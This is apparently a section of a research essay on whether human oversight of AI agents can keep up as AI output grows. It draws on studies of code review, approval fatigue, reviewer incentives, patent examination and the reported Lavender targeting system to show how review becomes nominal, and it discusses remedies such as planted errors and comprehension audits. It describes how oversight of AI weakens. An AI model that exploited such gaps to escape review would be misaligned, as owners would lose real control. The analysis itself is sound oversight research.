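### Giving each approval a larger job

The ceiling of 20 approvals an hour limits the number of jobs, but the owner can make each job larger. If agents become ten times faster and each job becomes ten times as large, the agents still work for 30 minutes between approvals. One person can then still run eleven agents, and 20 approvals cover ten times as much work. Liang cites the equivalent observation in computing, Gustafson's law, as a counterpoint to Amdahl's law. Gustafson's law holds that people use greater computing power to solve larger problems in the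 same time, not to solve the old ones faster.

Robot operators save attention similarly when they give one command to a whole group. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) explains that each robot then needs less attention, so one person can run more of them. Deliberation saves the most attention, since one decision by the wholesaler's board about which markets to enter can guide thousands of contracts.

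This reply answers the objection from Amdahl's law only if review takes longer at a much slower rate than jobs grow. Suppose job size grows in step with the speed-up and the human share was 5 per cent at the start. The owner then takes the following multiple of the rival's time:

| Growth in speed and job size | Review time stays constant | Review time grows with the square root of job size | Review time grows in proportion to job size |
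|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1 | 1.11 | 1.45 |
| 100 times | 1 | 1.45 | 5.95 |
| 1,000 times | 1 | 2.53 | about 51 |

Larger jobs remove the disadvantage if the review time per job stays constant, but they don't help if it grows in proportion to job size, because the owner then reviews the same work in bigger pieces.

AI agents are becoming able to do longer tasks. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated this at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months after Sonnet. A correction in March reduced the estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned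 that its test tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

These figures do not show how large a job an owner can hand over with only one approval. At the 50 per cent horizon half the jobs fail, so a reviewer who examines 20 an hour can accept only about ten, and has to work out which ones succeeded. The horizon also measures what models can do, which may be much more than people let them do. The length of Claude Code's median step without human intervention stayed fairly stable while METR's estimates were rising.

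Whether larger jobs take longer to review depends partly on what review involves. If a person has to read everything, review time grows in proportion to length. Long and colleagues cite estimates that agents write 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code a minute, while a person who is concentrating reads 20 to 40. At these rates, a person needs three and a half to ten minutes to read what an agent writes in one. Patent examiners face a similar problem. Naito compares an application that has three claims and a ten-page description with one that has fifty claims, 120 pages and eighty cited references. Each counts as one item, but examining the second as thoroughly as the first would take longer.

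The length of a change can also mislead reviewers about how much they need to check. Wang notes that changing one line of a chip design may affect the timing of the whole chip, while a long rewrite may change nothing that other parts rely on. A reviewer who can establish what each change affects may be able to approve the long rewrite sooner than the one-line change. The owner needs an accurate record of which parts depend on which to make this possible, and Wang warns that some changes require checking nearly everything again.

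Liang is more pessimistic, and argues that better agents reduce the human effort needed per unit of work but that total effort still grows in proportion to the size of the task. Liang acknowledges that this proportionality follows from the model's assumption that specifying, checking and correcting the work each take effort in proportion to its size, so the model isn't independent evidence for it. Liang also says the proportionality could fail if automated tests check the output, one instruction settles many smaller decisions, or an agent learns what its owner wants as it works.

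One of Liang's calculations supports the case for larger jobs. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, it completes a 100-step job without error only 37 per cent of the time. To keep the chance of an error-free stretch at 80 per cent, a person has to check the work about every 22 steps. Liang cites this as a reason checking remains a burden as agents improve, but at 99.9 per cent reliability the interval grows to about 223 steps, and each further tenfold cut in the error rate makes it about ten times longer. If the error rate falls as fast as jobs grow, the number of checks per job stays the same. Each check could still take longer, because there is more work to look through.

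The best available measurements of job size and review time come from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a software company before and after they began using AI. After a developer adopted AI, the average pull request (a set of code changes submitted for review) was about 37 per cent larger and spent about 12 per cent longer in review. If review time kept growing at this rate relative to job size, then at a thousandfold speed-up the owner in the last table would take only about 1.5 times as long as the rival.

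That extrapolates very far from a 37 per cent increase, and the measurements don't show that reviewers examined the larger pull requests closely enough. They cover how long a review took from start to finish, which can differ greatly from the time a person spent reading. Over the study period, the number of pull requests per reviewer also roughly doubled, and a smaller share of them received a written comment from a human. Some of the apparent time savings on larger pull requests may have come from reviewers examining them less closely.

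## What do people do when there is more to approve than they can examine?

A wholesaler's manager who can read 40 contracts a day can't keep up with an AI system that produces 4,000, even if company rules require her to read them all. Unless the wholesaler hires more managers, it has four options. It can slow the system to 40 contracts a day. It can let a backlog build, which after one five-day week would reach 19,800 contracts, or 495 days' work. The manager can spend only about seven seconds on each contract. Or she can read 40 properly and let the other 3,960 go out unread.

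A backlog that never clears has much the same effect as slowing the system down, because the firm still completes 40 contracts a day and its customers wait longer for them. Institutions that control what they take in can limit it openly. Naito notes that before arXiv capped submissions per person, its computer science section had already stopped accepting review articles and position papers that had not passed peer review.

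Whether the manager skims all 4,000 contracts or reads only 40, the review takes eight hours and the work goes out at full speed. Which method catches more bad contracts depends on the kind of error. A glance may be enough to spot a missing signature or a price with an extra zero, in which case skimming catches more. If the fault lies in how two clauses interact and takes the full twelve minutes to find, skimming catches nothing, while reading 40 still stops about two of the day's 200 bad contracts.

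The two also leave different records. A firm that releases 3,960 contracts unread knows which ones they are, and it can choose ones of low value and sample them later. Similarly, a navy that switches an air-defence weapon to automatic mode knows that no one is approving each shot. A firm whose manager skims has 4,000 approvals on file that look the same as the ones she gave when there were 40 a day. Skimming produces nominal approval, meaning approval given without enough examination to catch the problems it is meant to catch.

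Nominal approval is tempting because its harm comes later. Slowing down loses orders immediately, and releasing contracts unread breaks the firm's own rule. Skimming lets the firm follow its rule and maintain its output, and the firm may never trace the resulting losses to the manager's seven-second reviews. If it does, it can blame the manager. Naito cites the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position, who takes responsibility for a system's failures without having had real control over it.

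European data protection law tries to rule out token human review. According to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, regulators do not accept it for automated decisions that significantly affect people. The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the decision and the knowledge to weigh the data. An inspector can confirm both from a job description, but it is much harder to establish whether the reviewer used that knowledge in a particular case.

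### Formal and real authority

Economists had a theory of nominal approval long before AI systems produced work that needed approving. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but the board often follows the top executives, who often approve whatever the divisions propose.

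In their model, a superior and a subordinate have to choose a project, and at first neither knows which projects are good. The superior finds out with probability E, which she can raise by putting in more effort, and the subordinate finds out with probability e. If she is informed, she picks the project that suits her best, which is worth B to her. If only he is informed, he proposes his own favourite. That is worth αB to her on average, where α is a number between zero and one that measures how well their interests agree. She approves his proposal without knowing its merits, and she is right to do so, because some of the alternatives would do serious harm and she cannot tell which. Her expected payoff is

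EB + (1 − E)eαB − the cost of her effort

She can overrule him at any time, so she has full formal authority. But she has real authority only when she is informed, which happens with probability E.

A superior with many subordinates has less time to examine what each one proposes, so she "involuntarily endorses many suboptimal projects". Urgent decisions also leave her less time to examine proposals. Aghion and Tirole mention company directors and outside thesis examiners who get involved only when the finished document arrives, by which time they usually have to accept it.

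At 4,000 contracts a day, the wholesaler's manager has real authority over one contract in a hundred. The firm's loss depends on α, the value of the system's preferred deal as a fraction of the value of the deal the manager would have chosen. If the system always finds its preferred deal, the firm gets 90.1 per cent of the value it could have had when α is 0.9, and just over half when α is 0.5.

By the same formula, a superior who learns the merits of a project herself instead of relying on the subordinate gains (1 − eα)B, before subtracting her effort. The gain shrinks as the subordinate becomes better informed or their aims become more alike. With a fully informed AI system, reading a contract gains her a tenth of B when α is 0.9 and a hundredth when α is 0.99. An owner with a capable and obedient AI system therefore has little reason to examine its work, even when she has plenty of time.

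That is sensible only if she knows α, and she may not learn it even by checking the work. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises a theoretical result by De Véricourt and Gurkan that people who supervise a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are, because their checks are biased and they experiment too little.

Aghion and Tirole also see an advantage in overload. A subordinate whose superior rarely overrules him has more reason to look for good projects, and they conclude that in a sense the best organisations are always overloaded. An AI system presumably does not need this incentive, so its overloaded owner would lose control without getting more effort in return.

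### Why rare errors make checking expensive

Most firms pay someone to do the examining, but they then have to get that person to look. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, argued in 2025 that getting the person to look becomes more expensive as AI systems make fewer errors. Yin, Su and Li prove a more general version of this result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026).

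Suppose the wholesaler hires a reviewer for whom reading a contract carefully is a nuisance worth $2. If she reads carefully she catches every error, and if she approves unread she catches none. The firm can't observe her effort, so it pays her a bonus for each contract that turns out to be sound. When the AI system makes an error in one contract in ten, a reviewer who never reads anything still earns the bonus nine times out of ten. Reading carefully raises her chance of the bonus by only one tenth. A $10 bonus therefore makes care worth only $1 to her, and she won't bother. The bonus has to be at least $20. In general, if p is the share of contracts in which the system makes an error, the firm has to pay

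bonus ≥ cost of effort / p

If each bad contract costs the firm $10,000, the figures are as follows:

| Share of contracts with an error | Bonus needed per contract | Average loss that careful review prevents, per contract |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $20 | $1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | $200 | $100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $2,000 | $10 |

With one error in a hundred, careful review would take $2 of effort and prevent an average loss of $100. But the firm would have to pay $200 to get that review, so it does better without it. Organisations in this position may delay adopting better AI, rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps people alert, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine.

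The result rests on some strong assumptions. One is that the reviewer's pay can't fall below zero. A firm that could fine her $2,000 for every missed error would keep her careful for little more than an ordinary wage, but few employees could pay such a fine or would accept a job that carried it. Another is that pay depends only on whether the answers are right. Yin and colleagues prove that more complex schemes of this type, such as bonuses for a high score over many items, may slow the rise in pay but can't stop it. For a risk-neutral reviewer, the minimum pay still grows with the logarithm of 1/p. The result also assumes that the reviewer cares only about money and effort. Real reviewers may take pride in their work or fear dismissal, so the proof shows the direction of the incentive but not how strongly people respond to it.

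Yin and colleagues suggest that the firm plant errors in a small, random share of the items, for which it already knows the right answers, and pay the reviewer a bonus for each one she corrects. If it spoils one contract in twenty and pays $40 for each correction, careful reading earns her an average of $2 per contract, even if the AI itself rarely errs. The firm can also use planted errors to detect nominal approval, since a reviewer who never catches one is probably not reading. The method works only if she can't tell the spoiled contracts from ordinary ones, and it tests her only on kinds of error the firm has thought of. Checking the spoiled contracts also takes up a twentieth of her time, and seven seconds is too short to understand a contract, whatever the bonus.

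### Patent examiners with less time

The best evidence on the effect of having less time for each item comes from the research Naito cites on promoted examiners at the US patent office. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman used data on 1.4 million applications to follow individual examiners through a series of promotions. Each promotion cut the hours they had for an application by 10 to 15 per cent, so examiners at the highest level had about half as long as those at the lowest. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) reports that examiners at pay grade 14 granted patents at a rate 29 per cent higher than those at grade 7.

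Lack of time leads examiners to grant more patents, not just to make more mistakes in both directions, because the patent office approves by default. Frakes and Wasserman explain that the office presumes an application to be valid until the examiner shows otherwise. Examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application, and much of the work is looking for a reason to refuse. An examiner who runs out of time before finding one grants the patent. The SARC framework for AI agents sets the opposite default, so a shortage of reviewers leads to refusals and delays, which people notice.

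Promoted examiners are also more experienced, which suggests another explanation. Written Description (2014), a patent law blog, cites earlier work by Mark Lemley and Bhaven Sampat showing that experienced examiners grant more patents, with some evidence that this was not just because the lenient examiners stayed longest. Experienced examiners may grant more because they recognise sound applications sooner. Frakes and Wasserman found that the additional patents were of below-average quality, which fits their explanation better. But the additional patents would mostly be borderline cases whatever had made the examiners more lenient, so this finding isn't decisive.

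The study is useful here because the examiners had no AI to trust, only less time. Halving that time was associated with a marked change in their decisions, and the wholesaler's manager would have her time cut to a hundredth.

Peer reviewers in science, a field that AI has already changed, sometimes approve papers without fully examining them, though the cause is less clear. Naito reports that about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS and USENIX Security, two leading computer science conferences, contained at least two references that a language model had probably invented. Reviewers may never have routinely checked references, so they may have missed these out of habit rather than because they had more papers to read.

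### Missing errors without being busy

People also approve bad work when they have time to examine it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew Python to complete six short tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained an error that made an automated test fail, so participants saw a warning. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, an error the test did not detect. The instructions said that passing the test did not guarantee the code met every requirement. Participants worked on one task at a time and moved on when they were satisfied.

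The participants missed 43 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at four or five out of five. Their average confidence was nearly as high when they missed a defect as when they fixed one. After three tasks they saw their results. They fixed 51 per cent of silent defects in the second half, up from 28 per cent in the first, but their confidence hardly changed.

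In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory test, but in 23 of these the checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the example would not reveal this, and neither would testing a cancelled charge. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero but would not be. Participants produced evidence like this, which could expose the defect, in 35 cases. In five of those, they looked at the evidence and did not realise what it meant.

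A record of activity would therefore have overstated how well these people were overseeing the agent. Typing and cursor movement did not distinguish those who found a defect from those who missed it, and those who found one spent a larger share of their time not typing. They also took nearly twice as long (10.8 minutes against 5.8), although some of the extra time must have gone on fixing the defect.

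A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with a warning, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the difference as suggestive. If it holds up, reviewers of reliable systems may be less likely to catch silent defects, because they see long runs of correct work between failures.

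The 61 per cent miss rate is not a reliable estimate for professional programmers. The researchers chose the defects, and success ranged from 8 per cent on one task to 75 per cent on another. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent, while experience with AI agents made no difference. One participant, who felt the tasks were unimportant, said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher.

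Fabrizio Dell'Acqua ran an experiment in which he asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes an account of it from a book by Ethan Mollick, which says that recruiters with a high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with a low-quality one. Both groups had the same number of applications, so a larger workload doesn't explain the carelessness.

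Nominal approval has two separate causes, too little time and too much trust, and they need different remedies. Hiring reviewers or slowing the AI system gives people more time, which the participants in the coding study already had. Planted errors and more specific tests may correct misplaced trust, but they don't give reviewers more time. Only the shortage of time follows directly from growth in AI activity. Trust grows with the AI's reliability, and too much of it would be a problem even for a firm whose system never handled more than 40 contracts a day.

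Reviewers are likely to become busier and more trusting at the same time, because better systems do more work and make fewer mistakes. Suppose a system prepares 1,000 contracts, of which 10 per cent are bad, and reviewers catch 90 per cent of the bad ones. They miss ten. A better system prepares 10,000 contracts, of which 1 per cent are bad, so there are still 100 bad contracts. If the reviewers, now busier and more trusting, catch only 40 per cent of them, 60 bad contracts go out, six times as many as before, even though the system's error rate has fallen by a factor of ten.

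### Permission requests and military targets

Coding agents usually ask before they run a command or change a file. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent accepted 93 per cent of these requests, and it gave approval fatigue as a reason for letting software decide more of them. The figure alone doesn't show whether users examined the requests, because a user who read every one carefully would also accept 93 per cent if that share were harmless. Testing this would require planting harmful requests and measuring how often users refuse them.

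Many users let the agent proceed without asking for approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users did this in about a fifth of sessions and experienced users in over two-fifths. These users have openly stopped examining some actions, so they at least know what they haven't seen. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it worked, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users, which suggests that some had shifted their attention to monitoring the agent instead of withdrawing it.

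A permission request is also only one of several points at which a developer can control an agent. The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) did little real-time monitoring of agents. They relied mostly on reviewing the finished work, and before the agent started they restricted what it could do and planned the task with it. Someone who accepts every request but reads the final code closely may have given up little control, as long as no command does irreversible damage.

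The best-known report of hurried approval concerns military strikes, which can't be undone. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into Lavender, an AI system used by the Israeli army in Gaza. Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that the system had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. One described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, and checking dozens of targets a day. The check was mainly meant to confirm that the target was male, which would not reveal that the system had picked the wrong man. The officers said the army knew from testing a sample that about one identification in ten was wrong.

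The Israeli military disputed this account. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law. The two sides disagree about both what officers had to check and what they did.

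If the officers' account is right, it's hard to say whether the reviews were so short because of the volume of targets or because of trust in the system. Sixty targets at 20 seconds each take 20 minutes, so approvals alone did not fill an officer's day, and the decision to accept the system's results after testing a sample looks like trust. But at ten minutes each, sixty targets would have taken ten hours. To examine every target properly, an army would have needed many more officers or had to approve far fewer strikes.

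## What has happened in software development?

Programmers' tools record every change to a company's code and every review, so researchers can measure unusually well what happens in software development when AI produces work faster than people can examine it. A programmer proposes changes by submitting a pull request, which a colleague normally reads, comments on, and either approves or sends back for revision. Merging the pull request adds its changes to the shared code, and reverting it removes them. Where a company requires human approval, that approval comes just before the merge.

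### A company that set out to double its output

The 802 developers whom He and colleagues followed worked at a mid-sized company that makes customer support software for other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked the engineers to double their productivity within twelve months by using AI, and chose merged pull requests per engineer as the measure. The company paid for AI coding tools without limiting their use. Its records cover 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

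The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. By then the company labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as AI-authored, up from almost none.

It's harder to say how much of the increase AI caused, because developers chose when to start using it and how heavily. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months for co-workers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46 at the levels of use common in April 2026. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer first used AI and then kept growing with use. Two stricter statistical methods gave average effects of only 14 and 18 per cent, neither significant at the 5 per cent level.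 Reviewers faced the extra pull requests whatever the cause, so this uncertainty matters less for the argument about attention than for the one about productivity.

People don't seem to have gamed the target, for instance by splitting one change into several pull requests. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31 to 22 per cent. New features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. He and colleagues point out that none of these checks measures what the added code accomplished.

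### How the reviewers kept up

The company handled 3.1 times as many pull requests in April 2026 as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39 to 21 per cent.

Because the total tripled, these percentages hide how the amount of reviewing changed. The following table applies them to every 100 pull requests that the company handled at the start:

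| | At the start | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Human review with a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human review without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

These are approximations, but they fit what individual reviewers did. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The total number of commented reviews therefore rose only because more people were reviewing. If a written comment is a fair sign of close examination, then, as the first premise predicts, each person's capacity for careful review stayed about the same, and the extra work was approved without comment or merged with no human review. Comments are only a rough sign, since a reviewer can read a sound change closely and have nothing to say about it.

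The share of pull requests reviewed by AI rose from about 19 to 84 per cent and overtook the share reviewed by people within months of the mandate. The share reviewed by people fell, so AI reviewers replaced them to some extent rather than only adding a second check.

Among pull requests that people reviewed, AI-authored ones took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to merge than others by the same developer in the same month, after adjusting for size. They drew about 9 per cent more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision, which He and colleagues take to mean that reviewers engaged with them more, not that developers had more to redo. Developers may have used AI for more complicated changes, in which case AI authorship itself did not cause the delay. However, the 20 per cent figure is probably an underestimate, because late in the study the company started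 sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, which shortened the average wait.

The company sped up again because a smaller share of its work went through careful human review, which He and colleagues describe as routing work around human reviewers. The 90th-percentile time from first commit to merge climbed to about 66 hours through 2025, then came down in early 2026. But among merged pull requests that a human had reviewed with comments, the same measure rose from about 63 hours before the surge to a peak of about 114, and was still around 73 in 2026.

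How much control the company lost depends on which pull requests went without human review. If they were routine changes and people spent their time reviewing risky ones, it may have lost very little. He et al. recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can go without human review, set targets for depth of review as well as output, and keep track of the code that people no longer read. This company's official measure counted merged pull requests, so it showed that the number had doubled but not that the approvers had changed.

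### What flat revert rates can show

There was no obvious rise in problems when human reviewers examined less code, though one would expect a rise if they had been stopping a lot of bad code. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly over the study, and the merge rate fell only from 91 to 85 per cent. He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to repair AI-authored work soon after merging it. In the week after merging an AI-authored pull request, developers opened a bug fix in the same repository (the store that holds a project's code) 5.3 percentage points more often than after other pull requests. But they also opened a new feature 4.8 points more often, so they were busier in general, with no noticeable shift towards repairs.

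This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it doesn't show why one didn't happen. The AI reviewers may have caught the faults that people used to catch, in which case the company's code now depends on them staying as reliable as they have been so far. Human reviewers may never have caught many faults; if so, the company gave up a check that did little to stop serious ones. Developers may also have given AI the safer changes.

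Reverts also reflect only some failures. Before a change is reverted, someone has to notice a fault, trace it to that change, and decide that undoing the change is better than patching the fault. An undiscovered security hole doesn't lead to a revert, and neither does a function that duplicates an existing one. Such faults can build up for years. The people best placed to notice them are those who know the code well, and that knowledge comes partly from reviewing it.

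The total number of reverts still rose. At April 2026 levels of AI use, a developer had 1.8 times as many pull requests and 1.4 times as many reverts as before. This may be a good trade for a company that ships more features.

### Review in public AI projects

One company with a target and unlimited AI tools may not be typical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* examines a wider sample of 2,135 public repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. It compares the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. By the end, 17 per cent of pull requests carried traces of AI, such as an automatic note naming the tool. The true share of AI-assisted pull requests must be higher, because many tools leave no trace. Between early 2024 and spring 2026, the median amount of code that regular contributors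 submitted in a quarter rose by 183 per cent.

The study treats 42 "fleet" accounts separately. Each merged at least 300 pull requests in some quarter, a volume that suggests automation, although the study didn't check what they submitted. It also repeats the analysis on a constant panel of 332 repositories that were active in every quarter, to separate changes within projects from changes in which projects exist. Pooling its monthly figures gives these shares of merged pull requests that a human other than the author reviewed:

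| | All repositories, early 2024 | All repositories, April–June 2026 | Constant panel, early 2024 | Constant panel, April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trace of AI | 77% | 78% | 78% | 83% |
| Traces of AI | – | 70% | – | 75% |
| Fleet accounts | 49% | 22% | 49% | 46% |

Ordinary pull requests got human review as often as before. The rate was lower where there were traces of AI use, but this gap disappeared when the study gave more weight to repositories with more regular contributors.

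The large fall in the review rate is among the fleet accounts, and it nearly disappears in the constant panel. In those 332 repositories the rate dropped to about a third in early 2026 and then recovered, so the older projects mostly kept reviewing this work. The unreviewed pull requests accumulated in repositories outside the panel, many of them new or newly active, while fleet accounts grew from 5 to 15 per cent of all merges. The share of work that humans review can fall in this way even if no project stops reviewing. That resembles the argument's prediction about competition, but these figures don't show the newer projects taking users or funding from the older ones.

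The trend in comments is more consistent. In early 2024 human reviewers wrote about four comments for every thousand lines of code they reviewed. By June 2026 they wrote 1.8 where there was no trace of AI and 1.4 where there was, and the constant panel shows a similar decline. Outside the fleet accounts, the monthly figures imply that reviewers wrote about twice as many comments in spring 2026 as in early 2024, but spread them over more than four times as much code. *Comprehension Audits* calls the falling rate suggestive of reduced attention. The evidence supports little more than that, because the rate would also fall if AI wrote wordier code or made fewer of the small mistakes that reviewers used to point out.

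By contrast, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), another study of public code, found that human review of coding agents' work on GitHub had become more common. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests written by agents had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14 per cent, the same as for pull requests written by people. Many developers seem to have merged agents' work unchecked at first and later decided to review it.

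This result depends on who counts as a reviewer. For 40 per cent of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the work was the developer who had told the agent to do it. Agents' work gets independent review more often than human work does if she counts as a reviewer, and less often if she counts as the author. Either way, her reading provides some human control, because she didn't write the code and is seeing it for the first time. But there is no second person who might disagree with her about whether the change was a good idea.

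The trend on GitHub doesn't contradict what happened at He and colleagues' company. Maintainers of public projects often receive code from strangers and have no executive asking them to merge twice as much of it. When reviewers are scarce, people are under pressure to skip review, and whether they do probably depends on who bears the consequences.

### Is human review worth keeping?

Programmers disagree sharply about whether humans still need to review code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes the two extremes. The software company StrongDM tells its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans", and some researchers say that agents have made human inspection obsolete. But guidelines from OWASP, a software security organisation, and Debian, a volunteer-run operating system project, require human review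 of every pull request, for security and so that a person is responsible for the code.

Those who see review as waste can point to the delays, the flat revert rates, and how often people approve faulty code even when they have time to check it. If human review adds a day and catches little, a company can drop it and finish a day sooner with little harm.

Those who defend review say that catching faults is only part of its purpose. Agarwal and colleagues collected practitioners' arguments from blogs and online forums, and many of these are about understanding. Programmers learn code they didn't write by reviewing it, and senior programmers use reviews to teach junior ones. Agarwal and colleagues describe a loop in which overloaded reviewers skim, understand the code less well, and are then worse at reviewing the next change. If this is right, the first premise is too optimistic, because review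 capacity would shrink under pressure instead of staying constant. The loop is a hypothesis drawn from online posts, some written by vendors and some perhaps by AI, and nobody has yet measured how strong it is.

Newman and colleagues conducted 24 interviews with reviewers and collected 2,590 survey responses at a large software company where AI tools are widely available. Among those who could compare reviewing now with reviewing before AI-assisted coding, 56 per cent found it harder to keep up and 22 per cent found it easier. Forty-two per cent felt more pressure to review quickly, and 13 per cent felt less. Forty-seven per cent said it had become more common for them to review less thoroughly than they wanted, while 19 per cent said it had become less common. "They want an approval, they don't want a review," one interviewee said of colleagues in a hurry. But respondents didn't report a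 clear increase in pull requests merged before they could review them, so the problem at this company seems to be more that reviews are less thorough than that they are skipped. Only about 9 per cent of those invited responded, and people who struggle with reviewing may have been more likely to do so.

Of these developers who answered, 82 per cent had used AI for reviewing. Among respondents who assessed its effects, 78 per cent thought it improved the quality of their reviews and 68 per cent thought it made them faster. Yet those who used it found it no easier to keep up, and if anything slightly harder. Newman and colleagues suspect that heavy loads lead people to use AI, rather than that AI adds to the load, although 28 per cent said that its comments were hard or slow to verify at least half the time. The remedy that respondents most often ranked among their top two was for authors to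 check their own work before requesting a review. This shifts work to the author, whose time is also limited, but who knows what she asked the AI to do and may need less time to check whether it did so.

The survey also shows that more deliberation now happens during approval. Seventy-one per cent of respondents said that their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14 per cent disagreed. Authors also discuss designs with reviewers less often before submitting code, because AI makes it so easy to try an idea by building it. Reviewers then have to ask whether anyone wanted the change as well as whether it works. This deliberation used to happen once, before the work began, and now makes each review longer.

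Inside AI companies, some researchers have already stopped reading much of the code. *Comprehension Audits* quotes Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who wrote that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". The paper proposes audits instead of a return to reading every line. An independent auditor would pick a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and question the people responsible, who would have to answer without help from AI. If they couldn't explain the work, they would have to stop developing it, and hold back any release that depended on it, until they could. If a quarter of a lab's projects would fail such an audit, auditing 17 at random would give a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If one in twenty would fail, the lab would need 90 audits for the same chance.

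The number of audits depends on the failure rate, not on the amount of code, so the auditors' work need not grow with AI output. The researchers' work might, because they would have to understand everything the auditors could ask them about. They could keep up only if understanding a large AI-written project took much less time than reading it. There is no record of the proposal being used, so it is unknown how much time a lab would lose to it.

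### More code and more customers

The company that He and colleagues studied fits the first half of the argument well. Output grew much faster than reviewing capacity, careful review became slower, and the company let more work through without it. There is much less evidence for the second half, which concerns rivals. The pressure on reviewers came from an internal target. The chief technology officer may have had competitors in mind, but the records don't show how sales would have changed if the company had reviewed everything and merged less.

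Other figures cast doubt on how much a company gains from producing more code. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding rise in downloads. In older data on more than 10,000 developers, cited in Farrag's *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), merged pull requests rose by 98 per cent and review time by 91 per cent, but companies delivered software no better than before. These numbers match figures published in 2025 by Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring engineering teams and so has an interest in finding problems to measure.

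The gap between code and releases may exist because human review, testing and other slow steps hold back finished work. If so, a rival that removed them would pull ahead, as the argument says. Or much of the extra code may be worth little to anyone, in which case a company that reviews carefully and merges less loses little that its customers would have paid for. The releases that did get through brought no rise in downloads, which fits the second explanation better. But downloads may take time to respond, and they are a poor measure of success for software that businesses buy under contract.

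To find out whether companies lose customers by keeping human review, researchers would have to compare companies that kept it with similar ones that dropped it, and follow their sales for several years. Comparing dissimilar companies could be misleading. A bank's software supplier has more reason to keep human review than a mobile game maker, and its customers are also slower to leave, so it might keep its market share for reasons unrelated to code review.

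## Can people stay in charge without examining each action?

A company that merges more code without a human reading it may still control its software. Whether it does depends on premise 3, that staying in charge takes human attention in proportion to AI activity. That premise may not hold for an owner who sets limits, reviews the difficult cases and spot-checks the rest instead of approving every action. Whether these methods are good enough depends on what the owner wanted approval to achieve.

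### Why review an obedient system?

An owner whose AI system tries to do what she wants still has reasons to look at its work. The system may make mistakes. Her instructions may be unclear, as when "find us a cheaper supplier" leaves open whether she would accept slower delivery. She may have changed her mind since she gave them. She may be legally responsible for the result. And she may want to make some decisions herself, no matter how well the system would make them.

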